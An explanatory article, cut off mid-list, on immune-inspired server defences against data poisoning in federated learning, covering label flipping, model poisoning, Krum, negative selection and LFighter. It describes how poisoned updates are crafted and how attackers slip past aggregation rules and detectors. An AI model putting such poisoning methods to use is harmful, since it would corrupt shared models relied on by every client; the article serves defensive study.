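# Immune-inspired defences against data poisoning in federated learning

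## What is data poisoning in collaborative training, and what do its defences take from the immune system?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without collecting the data in one place. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends this local model to a coordinating server, which combines the local models into a new global model. Because the server never receives the training examples, it cannot check them for corruption. If a client trains on corrupted data, either out of malice or because an intruder has altered its records, the corruption passes into the global model and from there to every other client. Corrupting training data to damage or steer the trained model is called data poisoning.

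Most defences run on the server and examine what the clients send back. One family is modelled on the vertebrate immune system, which must tell the body's own molecules from an invader's without a complete list of invaders, and which responds faster to an invader it has met before. In these defences, the features of a suspect local model correspond to the invader's molecules, and a stored record of past attacks corresponds to immunity after an illness. The server usually responds by reducing the suspect client's share in the global model. The size and importance of that share depend on how the server does its averaging.

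### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each selected client splits its data into small batches. For each batch it works out in which direction the model's prediction error falls fastest and moves the parameters a small step that way, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its local model, and the server takes a weighted average:

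$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the local model of client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total over the participating clients. A client with twice the data gets twice the weight. The server then sends out $w_{t+1}$ and the next round starts.

Averaging two neural networks parameter by parameter does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate samples of 600 images each. When the two started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting all clients in a round from the same global model.

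The formula has a second form that is more useful for thinking about attacks. Call the difference between a client's local model and the global model it started from its local update, $\Delta^{k}=w_{t+1}^{k}-w_t$. Because the shares $n_k/n$ add up to one,

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta^{k}$$

so each client moves the global model by its own update times its share. Nothing in the formula limits the size of $\Delta^{k}$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved what follows from this: under any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single participant who knows what the others sent can make the result equal any vector at all. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose ten clients have equal shares and nine of them return 0.5 for some parameter. If the tenth wants the average to be 2, it sends 15.5.

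A client that only corrupts its data has much less freedom, because its update still comes from ordinary training on the bad examples. Its share of the new global model can still be large, because that share depends only on the data of the clients in that round, and there may be few of them. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, simulated 50 clients with equal amounts of data and let five take part in each round, so each selected client supplied a fifth of the new global model. If five of the 50 clients were poisoned and the draw was random, about 42 per cent of rounds would include at least one of them. The count $n_k$ is another weak point if the server has to rely on the client to report it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists clients that train on a small dataset and pretend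 it is a large one among known forms of cheating.

The honest clients then begin their next round from the damaged model, and their training helps it recover. Tolpegin and colleagues observed that the global model could still converge to good accuracy when the poisoning stopped early, so an attacker does more damage by taking part in the later rounds. McMahan and colleagues identified clients that send corrupted updates as a practical problem but left it outside the scope of their work.

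### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls a client can interfere at two points. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and then runs the normal training software on them. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the local update, for instance by reversing its direction, adding noise, or enlarging it until it outweighs the honest updates. The 15.5 in the example above is model poisoning, because no plausible dataset would produce it.

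Model poisoning is the stronger attack, but it requires more of the attacker. Tolpegin and colleagues studied data poisoners who could edit only the data on their own devices. These attackers did not need to know the model's architecture, the loss function (the measure of prediction error) or the other clients' data, and they did not have to tamper with the software, so the attack is within reach of people with no expertise. Data poisoning is also awkward to defend against, because the poisoner's update comes from the same procedure as everyone else's and need not be unusually large. Some authors use "model poisoning" for any attack that ends in a bad model, including attacks on the data.

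Label flipping, the simplest kind of data poisoning, changes the labels of training examples and leaves the inputs as they are. The usual illustration is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Suppose a client holds 600 of them, roughly 60 of each digit. In a targeted flip, the attacker picks a source class and a target class, say 7 and 1, and relabels every 7 as a 1. The other 540 or so images keep their correct labels, so the client still trains the model to read the other nine digits properly. In an untargeted flip, the attacker tries to make the model read all digits badly by replacing every label with a random digit, which leaves about one label in ten correct by chance.

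The targeted version is harder to notice. If the global model misread every 7 and made no other mistake, its overall accuracy would still be about 90 per cent. Researchers therefore also report recall for the class under attack, which here is the share of true 7s that the model labels as 7. In one of the image tests by Tolpegin and colleagues, recall for the attacked class fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

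Raj P V and colleagues describe a distance-aware variant of label flipping, in which the attacker computes the average feature vector of each class (the features are the network's internal summary of an image) and flips labels between classes whose averages are close together. For digits, these might be 4 and 9. Their survey also covers data poisoning without false labels. In clean-label attacks, the attacker modifies the inputs slightly and keeps the true labels. Other attackers generate artificial training samples or add material from an unrelated domain. Several clients may also collude, or one attacker may register many false clients, which is known as a Sybil attack. A defence that works against a simple 7-to-1 flip may not work against any of these attacks.

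### Honest clients whose data differ

Much of statistics assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every example is a separate draw from the same source. If the training examples were divided among clients at random, the prediction error a client measures on its own data would, on average, equal the error over all the data. McMahan and colleagues call the setting non-IID when this equality does not hold, and a client's local error can then be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall error. They regard non-IID data as the normal case. A phone, for example, holds one person's photographs and messages. *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) gives the example of hospitals, whose patients differ in age and illness and whose records differ in quality.

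To imitate such differences on a benchmark, researchers have to create them. A common and rather extreme method gives each client images of only two digits. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this split pathological. A milder alternative is FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in which each writer's characters go to one client.

An honest client with unusual data can look like an attacker, which is a problem for any defence. If a client holds only 3s and 8s, nothing in its training rewards the answer "7", so its local model drifts towards never giving that answer. A client that has relabelled all its 7s as 1s also pushes the model away from answering "7". The two updates differ, because the attacker raises the score for "1" on images of a 7 and the honest client has no such images, but a crude comparison may put both outside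 the main group. Tests that distribute the data among clients at random, as those of Tolpegin and colleagues did, remove this difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues warn that results on MNIST, whose classes are balanced and easily separated, can overstate how well a method will do on harder images.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The first defences, known as robust aggregation, replaced the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. They grew out of older work on unreliable computers, in which a machine is called Byzantine if it may send any message, through a fault or by design. A poisoned client is a mild case of this. Blanchard and colleagues proposed one such rule, Krum, in 2017. They first considered selecting the one update closest to all the others, but found that two colluding attackers could defeat this method. The first attacker sends a distant update, which shifts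 the centre of the whole group towards it. The second sends an update at exactly that centre, which the method then selects.

Krum therefore ignores distant neighbours. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $m$ clients in a round are bad, and gives each update $\Delta^{i}$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert \Delta^{i}-\Delta^{j}\rVert^{2}$$

where $N(i)$ contains only the $m-f-2$ updates nearest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the round. The proof requires $2f+2<m$, so ten clients can include at most three attackers, and each update is then compared with its five nearest neighbours. It also requires that the honest updates be independent draws from one distribution, with a small spread relative to their average length. Non-IID data break that condition.

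Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of what the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, and averages the rest. If five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0, the ordinary mean is 1.96, the median is 0.2, and the mean after trimming one value from each end is about 0.23. Yin and colleagues also showed how much any such rule can hope for. With $m$ machines holding $q$ examples each, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the machines Byzantine, no algorithm can in general push the error in the learned parameters below the order of

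$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{q}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qm}}$$

even for well-behaved (strongly convex) learning problems. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and the median does so when each machine has enough data. The first term does not shrink as machines join, provided the attackers' fraction stays the same. Recruiting more clients is thus no cure for poisoning. The analysis again assumes that all machines draw their examples from one distribution.

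These rules remain in use, mostly as the baseline that newer defences have to beat. Raj P V and colleagues say they resist manipulation and still converge under attack, but may discard useful updates, require a lot of computation and perform poorly when client data differ strongly. They add that an attacker who manipulates parameters directly can get past all three rules, even with partial knowledge of the system. Alhawas and Rassam also hold that non-IID data can undermine them. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, an extension of Krum, for its better results, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

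Median, trimmed mean and Krum also use only the current round's updates. A client that has sent poisoned updates for ten rounds is therefore treated like any other client in the eleventh, and the server has to detect the same attack again from scratch. An immune system remembers earlier infections, which is a large part of its appeal as a model.

### The immunology that the defences borrow

Brownlee's *Immune Algorithms* summarises for programmers the traditional account of the immune system, which is based on the distinction between self and non-self. Self means the body's cells and molecules, and non-self means everything else, particularly pathogens such as bacteria and viruses. Vertebrates have an innate system, which is ready from birth and responds in much the same way to broad classes of pathogen, and an adaptive system, which learns to recognise particular pathogens. The defences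 discussed here draw mainly on the adaptive system.

An antigen is a molecule that the immune system recognises, often a fragment of a pathogen's surface. White blood cells called B cells carry receptors that bind to antigens, and each B cell has receptors of only one shape. The body generates these shapes by shuffling gene segments at random, not by tailoring them to known pathogens. This produces so many shapes that some B cell is likely to bind to almost any antigen. The strength of the binding is called affinity.

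Clonal selection, a theory that the Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed in 1957, describes what happens after a match. A B cell that binds an antigen divides into many copies. The copies mutate slightly, and those with higher affinity multiply further, so the average fit improves over the days of an infection. Some of the descendants release their receptors into the blood as antibodies, proteins that attach to the antigen and either block the pathogen or mark it for destruction. Others become memory cells and persist long after the infection has gone. Immunity to measles, for example, typically lasts for life. Memory cells explain why, as Brownlee describes, a first infection may take weeks to clear while a second infection with the same pathogen ends quickly.

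Random receptors are dangerous because some will fit the body's own molecules. The body removes or silences most cells with such receptors while they mature, and the resulting restraint towards the body's own molecules is called tolerance. T cells, another class of white blood cells, go through this test in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone. Computer scientists later copied the procedure as the negative selection algorithm. When tolerance fails, the immune system attacks healthy tissue, which is called autoimmunity. In type 1 diabetes, for example, it destroys the cells that make insulin.

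### From computer viruses to poisoned models

Proposals to use immunological theory in machine learning date from the 1980s, and by Brownlee's account the field of artificial immune systems emerged in the early 1990s. Its first papers applied rather abstract models of the immune system to learning, control and optimisation, but the field became defined by its work on computer security. In 1994, Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues published a method of self/non-self discrimination for computers, which treats a machine's legitimate contents as self and unexpected changes as non-self. In the same year, Jeffrey Kephart described an immune system against computer viruses that would extract a signature from a new virus and store it to recognise the virus next time. The analogy suited security because computers face real intruders, and a defender who lists only known attacks will miss new ones.

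Three families of algorithm came out of this period: negative selection, clonal selection, and immune networks, in which artificial cells stimulate and suppress one another as well as reacting to antigens. All three are still in use. In *HAIS-IDS*, Soni, Bhatt and Yadav (2025) present an intrusion detector for networks of connected devices that has two immune layers and represents new classes of attack as antibodies. *Preventing model poisoning through artificial immune networks* (2025) uses an immune network that clones and mutates artificial B cells to defend machine learning against manipulated training data.

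The idea needs some adjustment for federated learning because the server receives only local updates and is not allowed to see the data behind them, whereas an intrusion detector can inspect the traffic or file itself. Memory also weakens privacy. McMahan and colleagues counted it as a privacy advantage that the server could discard each update after use and did not need to know who had sent it. A defence that keeps a history for each client needs to know who sent each update and has to retain some information from it.

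The table pairs the biological terms with their counterparts in these defences. A detector is a stored pattern that flags any local update close enough to it.

| Biological term | Counterpart in federated learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Self | Local updates from honest clients | The body's own molecules stay largely the same for life. Honest updates change from round to round as the model improves, and an honest client with rare data looks foreign. |
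| Non-self | Local updates from poisoned clients | A pathogen is a separate organism. A client that flips one label still trains correctly on the rest of its data, so most of its update is sound. |
| Antigen | The features of a local update that the server checks for poisoning | Receptors bind to the pathogen itself. The server sees an indirect trace of the data, and the designer decides which features to check. |
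| Antibody | A detector | An antibody helps to disable what it binds. A detector only raises a flag, and a separate rule decides what happens to the client's weight. |
| Affinity | The similarity score between a detector and a local update | Binding strength is a physical fact. A similarity score depends on the chosen distance measure, and the alarm depends on a threshold that someone has to set. |
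| Clonal selection | Copying and varying the detectors that matched an attack | The body tests its mutated cells against real antigen. A server seldom has a confirmed attack to test against. |
| Memory cells | Immune memory: a stored record of past attacks or past client behaviour | The measles virus changes little. An attacker can switch to another pair of labels, and the same attack may leave a different trace once the global model has moved on. |
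| Tolerance | Screening detectors so that they do not flag honest updates | The thymus displays the body's own molecules to young T cells. A server often has no set of updates that it knows to be honest. |
| Autoimmunity | A false positive: an honest client treated as malicious | Autoimmune disease harms the tissue under attack. A false positive also harms the global model, which loses what only that client's data could teach it. |

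## How can a server recognise a poisoned local model?

A server looking for poisoned clients receives many local updates but usually has no example of the attack. Negative selection, an immune-inspired algorithm modelled on the thymus, needs only examples of normal behaviour. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) designed it to detect changes in stored files, in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls their work the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

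### Negative selection

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, which Forrest and colleagues call censoring, the defender collects samples of normal behaviour, generates detectors at random and discards every detector that matches a normal sample. In the second, the defender compares new data with the surviving detectors and treats any match as a sign of tampering.

Their example splits a 32-bit string into eight pieces: 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011. The random candidate detectors are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. The defender discards 1000 and 1001 because they already occur in the string, and keeps 0111 and 0101. If a virus later changes the last piece from 0011 to 0111, the changed piece matches the detector 0111.

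Longer strings hardly ever match exactly. Forrest and colleagues therefore counted two strings as matching if they agreed in at least $r$ adjacent positions. Let $P_M$ be the probability that two random strings match in this sense, $N_S$ the number of normal strings, and $P_f$ the probability of missing a random change that the defender is willing to accept. The number of detectors needed, $N_R$, and the number of random candidates needed to find them, $N_{R_0}$, are then

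$$N_R\approx\frac{-\ln P_f}{P_M},\qquad N_{R_0}=\frac{N_R}{(1-P_M)^{N_S}}$$

The denominator on the right is the probability that a candidate survives censoring. For 32-bit strings and $r=8$, $P_M$ is about 0.05, so 46 detectors should miss a change only 9 per cent of the time, regardless of how much data they protect. Most of the computation goes into finding those 46. Forrest and colleagues had to generate 69 candidates on average with 8 normal strings, and 34,915 with 128. The detectors in the larger test caught 84 per cent of changes, somewhat fewer than the theory predicted.

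In federated learning, detectors are points in space instead of strings, and each matches any update within a fixed distance. Suppose the server summarises each local update as two numbers, the amounts by which it raises the model's scores for "7" and "1". The server knows that two updates, (0.9, 0.1) and (1.0, −0.2), are normal, and it sets the matching radius at 0.5. A random candidate detector at (0.7, 0.2) is only 0.22 from the first normal update, so the server discards it. Candidates at (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.7) are at least 1.0 from both normal updates, so the server keeps them as detectors.

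A client that has relabelled its 7s as 1s sends (−0.6, 0.5), which lowers the score for "7" and raises the score for "1". This point is 0.1 from the detector at (−0.5, 0.5), so the server correctly flags the client. An honest client that holds many 1s and very few 7s sends (0.2, 0.9). This point is 0.22 from the detector at (0.1, 0.7), so the server wrongly flags this client too.

The false positive comes from a gap in the normal sample. If the server had also held a normal update at (0.3, 0.8), it would have discarded the detector at (0.1, 0.7), and the honest client would have passed. Conversely, if the poisoned update (−0.6, 0.5) had been in the normal sample, the server would have discarded the detector at (−0.5, 0.5) and accepted the attack. Forrest and colleagues state that the data must be uncorrupted when the defender generates the detectors. Even with clean data, the server can miss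 an attack that no detector covers. For example, a client that relabels 7s as 9s might send (−0.6, −0.2), which would pass because the nearest detector is 0.7 away.

A file is also easier to protect than a stream of updates. Forrest and colleagues thought their method was most relevant to data that stay fairly stable, but honest updates change as the global model improves. A server would have to either generate new detectors every few rounds, each time from a fresh sample known to be clean, or find features that change little during training.

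### Which features can serve as the antigen?

In the example, the attack happened to show up in the two-number summary. A real local update has thousands or millions of numbers, and the designer has to decide which of them the server compares.

The server can examine each client's whole update. This requires no guess about the attack, and it can work for small models. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel et al., 2022) plots updates from a digit recogniser with about 22,000 parameters. When the clients' data were IID, the poisoned updates separated easily from the honest ones. The same plot for ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, showed no usable separation. The early layers of such a network extract features, such as edges, that serve all classes, and a few false labels barely change these layers.

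Jebreel and colleagues looked instead at the output layer, which has one neuron for each class. Their reasoning starts with the way a classifier learns. The output neurons produce a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to one. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the class named by the label and 0 for all others. With the usual loss function (cross-entropy), the error at output neuron $i$ is

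$$\delta_i=p_i-y_i$$

If the scores go straight into softmax, the gradient for the weights leading into that neuron is the error $\delta_i$ times the activations of the layer below, which are the values its neurons produce for this input. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative error raises the class's score and a positive error lowers it.

Suppose a model gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.7 for "7", 0.2 for "1" and 0.1 for the other digits together. With the correct label, the error is −0.3 at the neuron for "7" and 0.2 at the neuron for "1". If an attacker flips the label to "1", the errors become 0.7 and −0.8. Both change sign, while the errors for the other eight digits stay the same. The flip therefore shows up in the weights of these two neurons. It remains visible as training proceeds because honest clients and attackers keep pushing those weights in opposite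 directions, while the errors for the other classes, on which they agree, shrink.

Jebreel and colleagues had one client train ResNet18 on its own images, first with the original labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs, and compared the two resulting gradients. A server can compute such a gradient from a local update by reversing the update's sign and dividing by the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

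| Part of the model | Length of honest gradient | Length of poisoned gradient | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Output neurons for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

A detector that compared whole updates would need to distinguish two vectors less than half a degree apart. In the components for the two affected neurons, the angle between the same vectors is more than 90 degrees. This result comes from one client in one experiment, but the derivation gives a reason to expect the pattern elsewhere.

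The defence built on this result, later known as LFighter, uses no immune algorithm. In each round, the server adds up all clients' gradient lengths for each output neuron and takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely source and target. An earlier method by Tolpegin and colleagues had to know the source class or try every class in turn. The server then sorts the clients into two groups by their gradients at those two neurons. It discards the smaller or more tightly packed group, assuming that attackers resemble one another more than honest clients do, and averages the rest.

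Jebreel and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, with up to half of the clients poisoned, and report that it worked in every setting. On the photographs, with moderately non-IID data and 40 per cent attackers, accuracy on the attacked class fluctuated during training about as much as it did with no attack, and roughly half as much as under plain averaging. In these tests, all attackers flipped the same pair of classes and trained exactly as instructed. Two groups of attackers flipping different pairs would leave traces in up to four neurons, but the server would examine only two. The procedure for IID and moderately non-IID data also discards a group of clients in every round, even when all clients are honest. This did little harm in the tests, but it could do more where the smaller group holds data that no one else has.

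The method needs a different version when each client holds only one class. Jebreel and colleagues gave ten of 100 clients the digit 7 and had four of those ten relabel their images as 1s. The four poisoned updates were close to those of the honest clients that held real 1s, because both groups were training the model to predict "1". In this setting, the server has to form a cluster for each class, compare clusters whose largest changes are to the same neuron, and discard the smaller one. This works only while the attackers are fewer than the honest clients of the target class. The server must also know roughly how the clients' data differ to choose between the two versions.

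Activations are the third candidate. They record what a local model computes for a given input, so they are closer to its behaviour than its parameters are. However, the server must run each local model on its own inputs to obtain them, and these must include images of the attacked class or the label flip will not show. Jebreel and colleagues object similarly to defences that score updates on a validation set, because a realistic set requires knowledge of the clients' data that the server should not have. Some designs nevertheless probe each client with test queries.

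### Too much space to cover

Even the smallest of these features is large for negative selection. The output layer of ResNet18 has 512 inputs, so the weights and biases of two output neurons come to 1,026 numbers, compared with two in the worked example.

In that example, if both numbers range from −1 to 1, a detector with a radius of 0.5 covers up to a fifth of the square. With ten numbers, a detector of the same radius covers about one part in 400,000 of the space. Covering the whole space would take far more than 400,000 detectors, because spheres leave gaps unless they overlap.

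Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems as Antibody Recognition Regions*, worked out why. The volume of a sphere with radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions is

$$V(n,r)=\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma\left(\frac{n}{2}+1\right)}\,r^{n}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. The denominator eventually grows faster than any power of $r$, so for a fixed radius the volume tends to zero as dimensions are added. A sphere of radius 1 has its greatest volume in five dimensions and almost none beyond 15 or so. Larger detectors create a different problem. In 41 dimensions a sphere of radius 3 has a volume of about 51 billion, while the cube that contains all the data has a volume of 1. The sphere still misses much of the cube, because most of a high-dimensional cube lies out towards its many corners and one sphere reaches only some of them.

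The number 41 comes from an earlier experiment. *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) applied negative selection with variable-sized detectors to records of network connections, each described by 41 features. The algorithm was trained only on normal records, then tested on normal and hostile ones. At its best setting it detected 2.7 per cent of the attacks. On average, it stopped after generating fewer than two detectors because it estimated that these already covered the space. The follow-up paper attributes this partly to the crude way the algorithm estimated coverage. With a coverage target of 80 per cent, it used as few as five random points, which allows an error of around 65 percentage points.

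A much simpler method, which Stibor and colleagues call positive selection, did far better on the same records. It stores every normal record and flags anything too far from all of them. At the smallest radius, 0.000005, it detected every attack with no false alarms. This result makes the method look better than it is, because the normal records in the test were the ones it had stored. A new normal record could easily have set off an alarm at that radius. The comparison still counts against negative selection, which had the same advantage and detected almost no attacks.

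Stibor and colleagues conclude that it makes more sense to model the normal data than to fill the space around them with detectors, since that space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The federated example partly supports this. If the server flags any update more than 0.5 from both normal updates, it catches the 7-to-1 attacker and also the 7-to-9 attacker, whom the detectors missed. But it also flags the honest client with few 7s, whose update is just over 1 away. Dropping the detectors removes the gaps in coverage but not the false positive, because the sample of normal updates has not improved.

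In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) found that negative selection and a simple form of positive selection both needed examples of attacks as well as normal data to classify accurately. A one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method that draws a boundary around the normal data, needed only the normal examples, which is a considerable advantage for a server with no confirmed attacks to learn from.

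Adding detectors cannot close every gap. In *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, D'haeseleer proved that for a large class of matching rules there are abnormal strings, which he calls holes, that no permissible detector can match. For example, suppose three-bit strings match when they agree in two adjacent positions, the normal strings are 011 and 110, and the attack is 010. Any detector that matches the attack either begins with 01 and also matches 011, or ends with 10 and also matches 110. Censoring removes detectors that match normal strings, so none is left to match the attack.

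This attack consists entirely of normal pieces in a new combination. Forrest and colleagues foresaw viruses built this way and suggested cutting the data into pieces of a different length at each site, so that the sites would have fewer pieces in common. They thought such a virus would be very hard to write. An attacker who flips labels produces something similar without effort, because most of the local update comes from ordinary training on correct labels.

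### Learning what is normal from a sample

The thymus faces the same sampling problem on a larger scale. T cells react to peptides, short protein fragments, and a young T cell meets only a fraction of the body's own peptides before it leaves the thymus. *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling* (Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues, *Science Advances*, August 2026) examines how this partial test can still prevent most attacks on healthy tissue.

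They built a mathematical model from measurements of gene activity and of receptor binding. If a T cell's receptor binds a set of peptides that makes up a share $T$ of all the peptides on display in the thymus, weighted by abundance, then the cell survives $k$ random encounters with probability

$$(1-T)^{k}$$

The expression has the same form as the survival probability of a random detector in the 1994 algorithm, except that it gives more weight to common peptides than to rare ones. In the model, a random sample of about 10 per cent of the body's own peptides is enough to avoid 90 per cent of the potential reactivity against the rest of the body, although only 35 to 70 per cent of self-reactive T cells are removed. The second figure is lower because the cells that escape tend to be those whose targets are scarce. Europa Press' *El sistema inmunitario usa aprendizaje automático para seleccionar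 células* (2026) reported the 90 per cent figure as the share of self-reactive T cells removed.

Meyer and colleagues attribute the result to two conditions that machine learning also needs in order to generalise. The sample must resemble the cases that come later, and similar cases must have similar outcomes. The immune system meets the first condition because peptides that are common in the body are usually common in the thymus (correlation 0.76), and fewer than one in a hundred is absent from the thymus. It meets the second because each receptor binds many related peptides, and the body's own peptides resemble one another more than random ones would. A T cell can therefore fail the test without meeting the exact peptide it binds best.

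A server can partly meet the second condition by choosing its features well. The angle between whole updates from an honest and a poisoned local model may be less than half a degree, even though the two require opposite decisions. Similar gradients are much more likely to come from clients of the same kind if the server compares only those at the affected output neurons.

The first condition is harder to meet. Meyer and colleagues simulated the loss of the gene *AIRE*, which activates many other genes in the thymus so that young T cells can meet proteins from distant organs. Without it, 15 per cent of the peptides disappeared from the sample. The T cells that were then very likely to survive disproportionately targeted the tissues that are damaged in people born without a working *AIRE*. The skewed sample thus harmed whatever it left out. In federated learning, that would be the client with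 few 7s or a hospital with unusual patients. Federated systems have no equivalent of *AIRE* to collect samples from every kind of client in advance.

The biological result comes from a simplified model. It treats encounters in the thymus as random and independent, and its account of binding rests on data for 25 peptides. *How different are self and nonself* (2026) presents a contrasting model, in which T cells can tell self from nonself only because the body's own peptides are one particular finite sample, with gaps between them that T cells can target. T cells would then be most sensitive to sequences one or two substitutions away from self. In machine learning, this would amount to memorising the training data, which normally fails on new cases. It would be a poor strategy for a server, because next round's honest updates are not in the stored sample and many would fall into the gaps.

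### Artificial immune networks

An artificial immune network places its cells where the data are, unlike negative selection, which places its detectors where normal data are absent. The idea comes from a 1970s theory that antibodies react to one another and so keep the immune system active even without an infection.

In a typical algorithm, each artificial B cell is a point in the same space as the data. When a new data point arrives, the cells closest to it multiply, and small mutations move some of the copies even closer (a step taken from clonal selection). If cells lie within a set distance of each other, called the suppression distance, the algorithm keeps only one of them. After many rounds, a small number of cells remains, spread over the regions where data have occurred. With a suppression distance of 0.4, the two normal updates in the earlier example, which are 0.32 apart, would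 end up sharing one cell.

The network would summarise the updates the server has seen, without having to cover regions where no updates fall. The server could then flag a new update that lay far from every cell. But the network forms cells for poisoned updates as well as honest ones, so the server needs another rule to decide which cells represent attacks, such as LFighter's rule that the smaller or denser group is the bad one. The server could also wrongly flag an honest client with rare data, whose update would again lie far from the other cells.

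*Preventing model poisoning through artificial immune networks*, by Ashir Mohabir and Wai Sze Leung, is the most direct proposal to use such a network against poisoning. Its abstract describes a discussion of how immune networks can be used, with practical implications for security. It does not mention federated learning or report any experiment, dataset or detection rate. An earlier project poster by Mohabir at the University of Johannesburg gives the intended setting as a network intrusion detector that learns from traffic. The poster lists the immune network as a planned outcome and contains no results.

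The proposal is therefore not evidence that an immune network can recognise a poisoned local model. On a federated server, the network would have to run on local updates instead of training examples, which would raise all the difficulties with features and sampling described above.

### Does the metaphor help?

These difficulties raise the question of whether the immune system is a good source of algorithms. Kenneth Sörensen's *Metaheuristics: the metaphor exposed* (2015) makes the best-known case against algorithms of this kind, criticising optimisation methods named after natural or social processes, from bee colonies to jazz musicians. Sörensen argues that their inventors often describe known techniques in the vocabulary of the metaphor, which hides how little is new and makes the methods hard to compare with existing ones. He thinks a method should be explained in ordinary technical terms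 and judged on what its components contribute.

Parts of Sörensen's criticism apply to negative selection, although he was not writing about anomaly detection. In plain terms, the method draws random points, rejects those near the normal data and uses the rest to approximate everything outside the normal region. This description raises the question Stibor and colleagues asked, which is why one should not model the normal region directly. The biological analogy was also loose from the start. Forrest and colleagues called their detectors antibodies although T cells had inspired them, and chose their matching rule and the equal-sized pieces to keep the mathematics simple.

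Researchers in the field also raised doubts. Stibor opened his 2006 dissertation, *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, by quoting a warning that human learning is not necessarily the best model for a learning machine.

The field's main defence of its approach is older than Sörensen's paper and rests more on design principles than on particular algorithms. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, argued that immune systems suit the imperfect, open environments in which computers operate. They listed features worth copying, including diversity, many layers of protection, no component that everything else has to trust, and acceptance of imperfect detection. D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*, claimed three practical advantages for negative selection: a defender can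 distribute it over many machines, run it locally on each, and balance its reliability against the resources it uses. Researchers can check such claims without reference to biology, which partly answers the criticism.

Distribution is the strongest of the three. Each site can draw its own random detectors, so an attacker who gets past one site will not necessarily get past the others. If a single set of detectors misses a change with probability 0.26, five independent sets all miss it about once in a thousand times. In federated learning, much of this benefit disappears because the updates arrive at one server. The server could still draw a new set of detectors each round, which would make it harder for an attacker to test an attack against them in advance. This would not help with holes, since no permissible detector matches them.

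Saket Navlakha, one of the senior researchers on the thymus study, told Europa Press that his group aims to study how the immune system solves basic problems of machine learning, not to build AI inspired by it. For a designer of defences, such work is useful mainly as a list of conditions to check. The 1994 algorithm uses the thymus's procedure of random generation and elimination. The 2026 study suggests that this procedure works in the body because of the sample it operates on, and a federated server has to obtain such a sample by other means.

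## How can a defence remember past attacks?

A server that has caught a poisoned client can store features of the poisoned update as an attack signature and compare later updates with it. This lets the server recognise the same attack when it comes from a client it has never seen. The server can also keep a record of each client's behaviour and trust clients with a bad record less. This record does not help with new clients, but it lets the server collect evidence against a client whose updates look only slightly suspicious in any one round.

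The signature store is the closer match to immune memory, because memory cells respond to a known antigen no matter who passed it on.

### Storing attack signatures with clonal selection

CLONALG, the clonal selection algorithm that de Castro and Von Zuben (2002), in *Learning and Optimization Using the Clonal Selection Principle*, developed for pattern recognition and then adapted to optimisation, can build such a store. On a federated server, it would start with a set of random detectors and a confirmed example of an attack, and repeat five steps:

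1. Measure the affinity of every detector to the attack.
2. Select the detectors with the highest affinity and copy them, making more copies of the better ones.
3. Mutate the copies, changing the better ones less.
4. Measure the affinity of the mutated copies. If the best copy fits the attack more closely than the memory cell already stored for it, the copy takes that cell's place.
5. Replace the detectors with the lowest affinity by new random ones.

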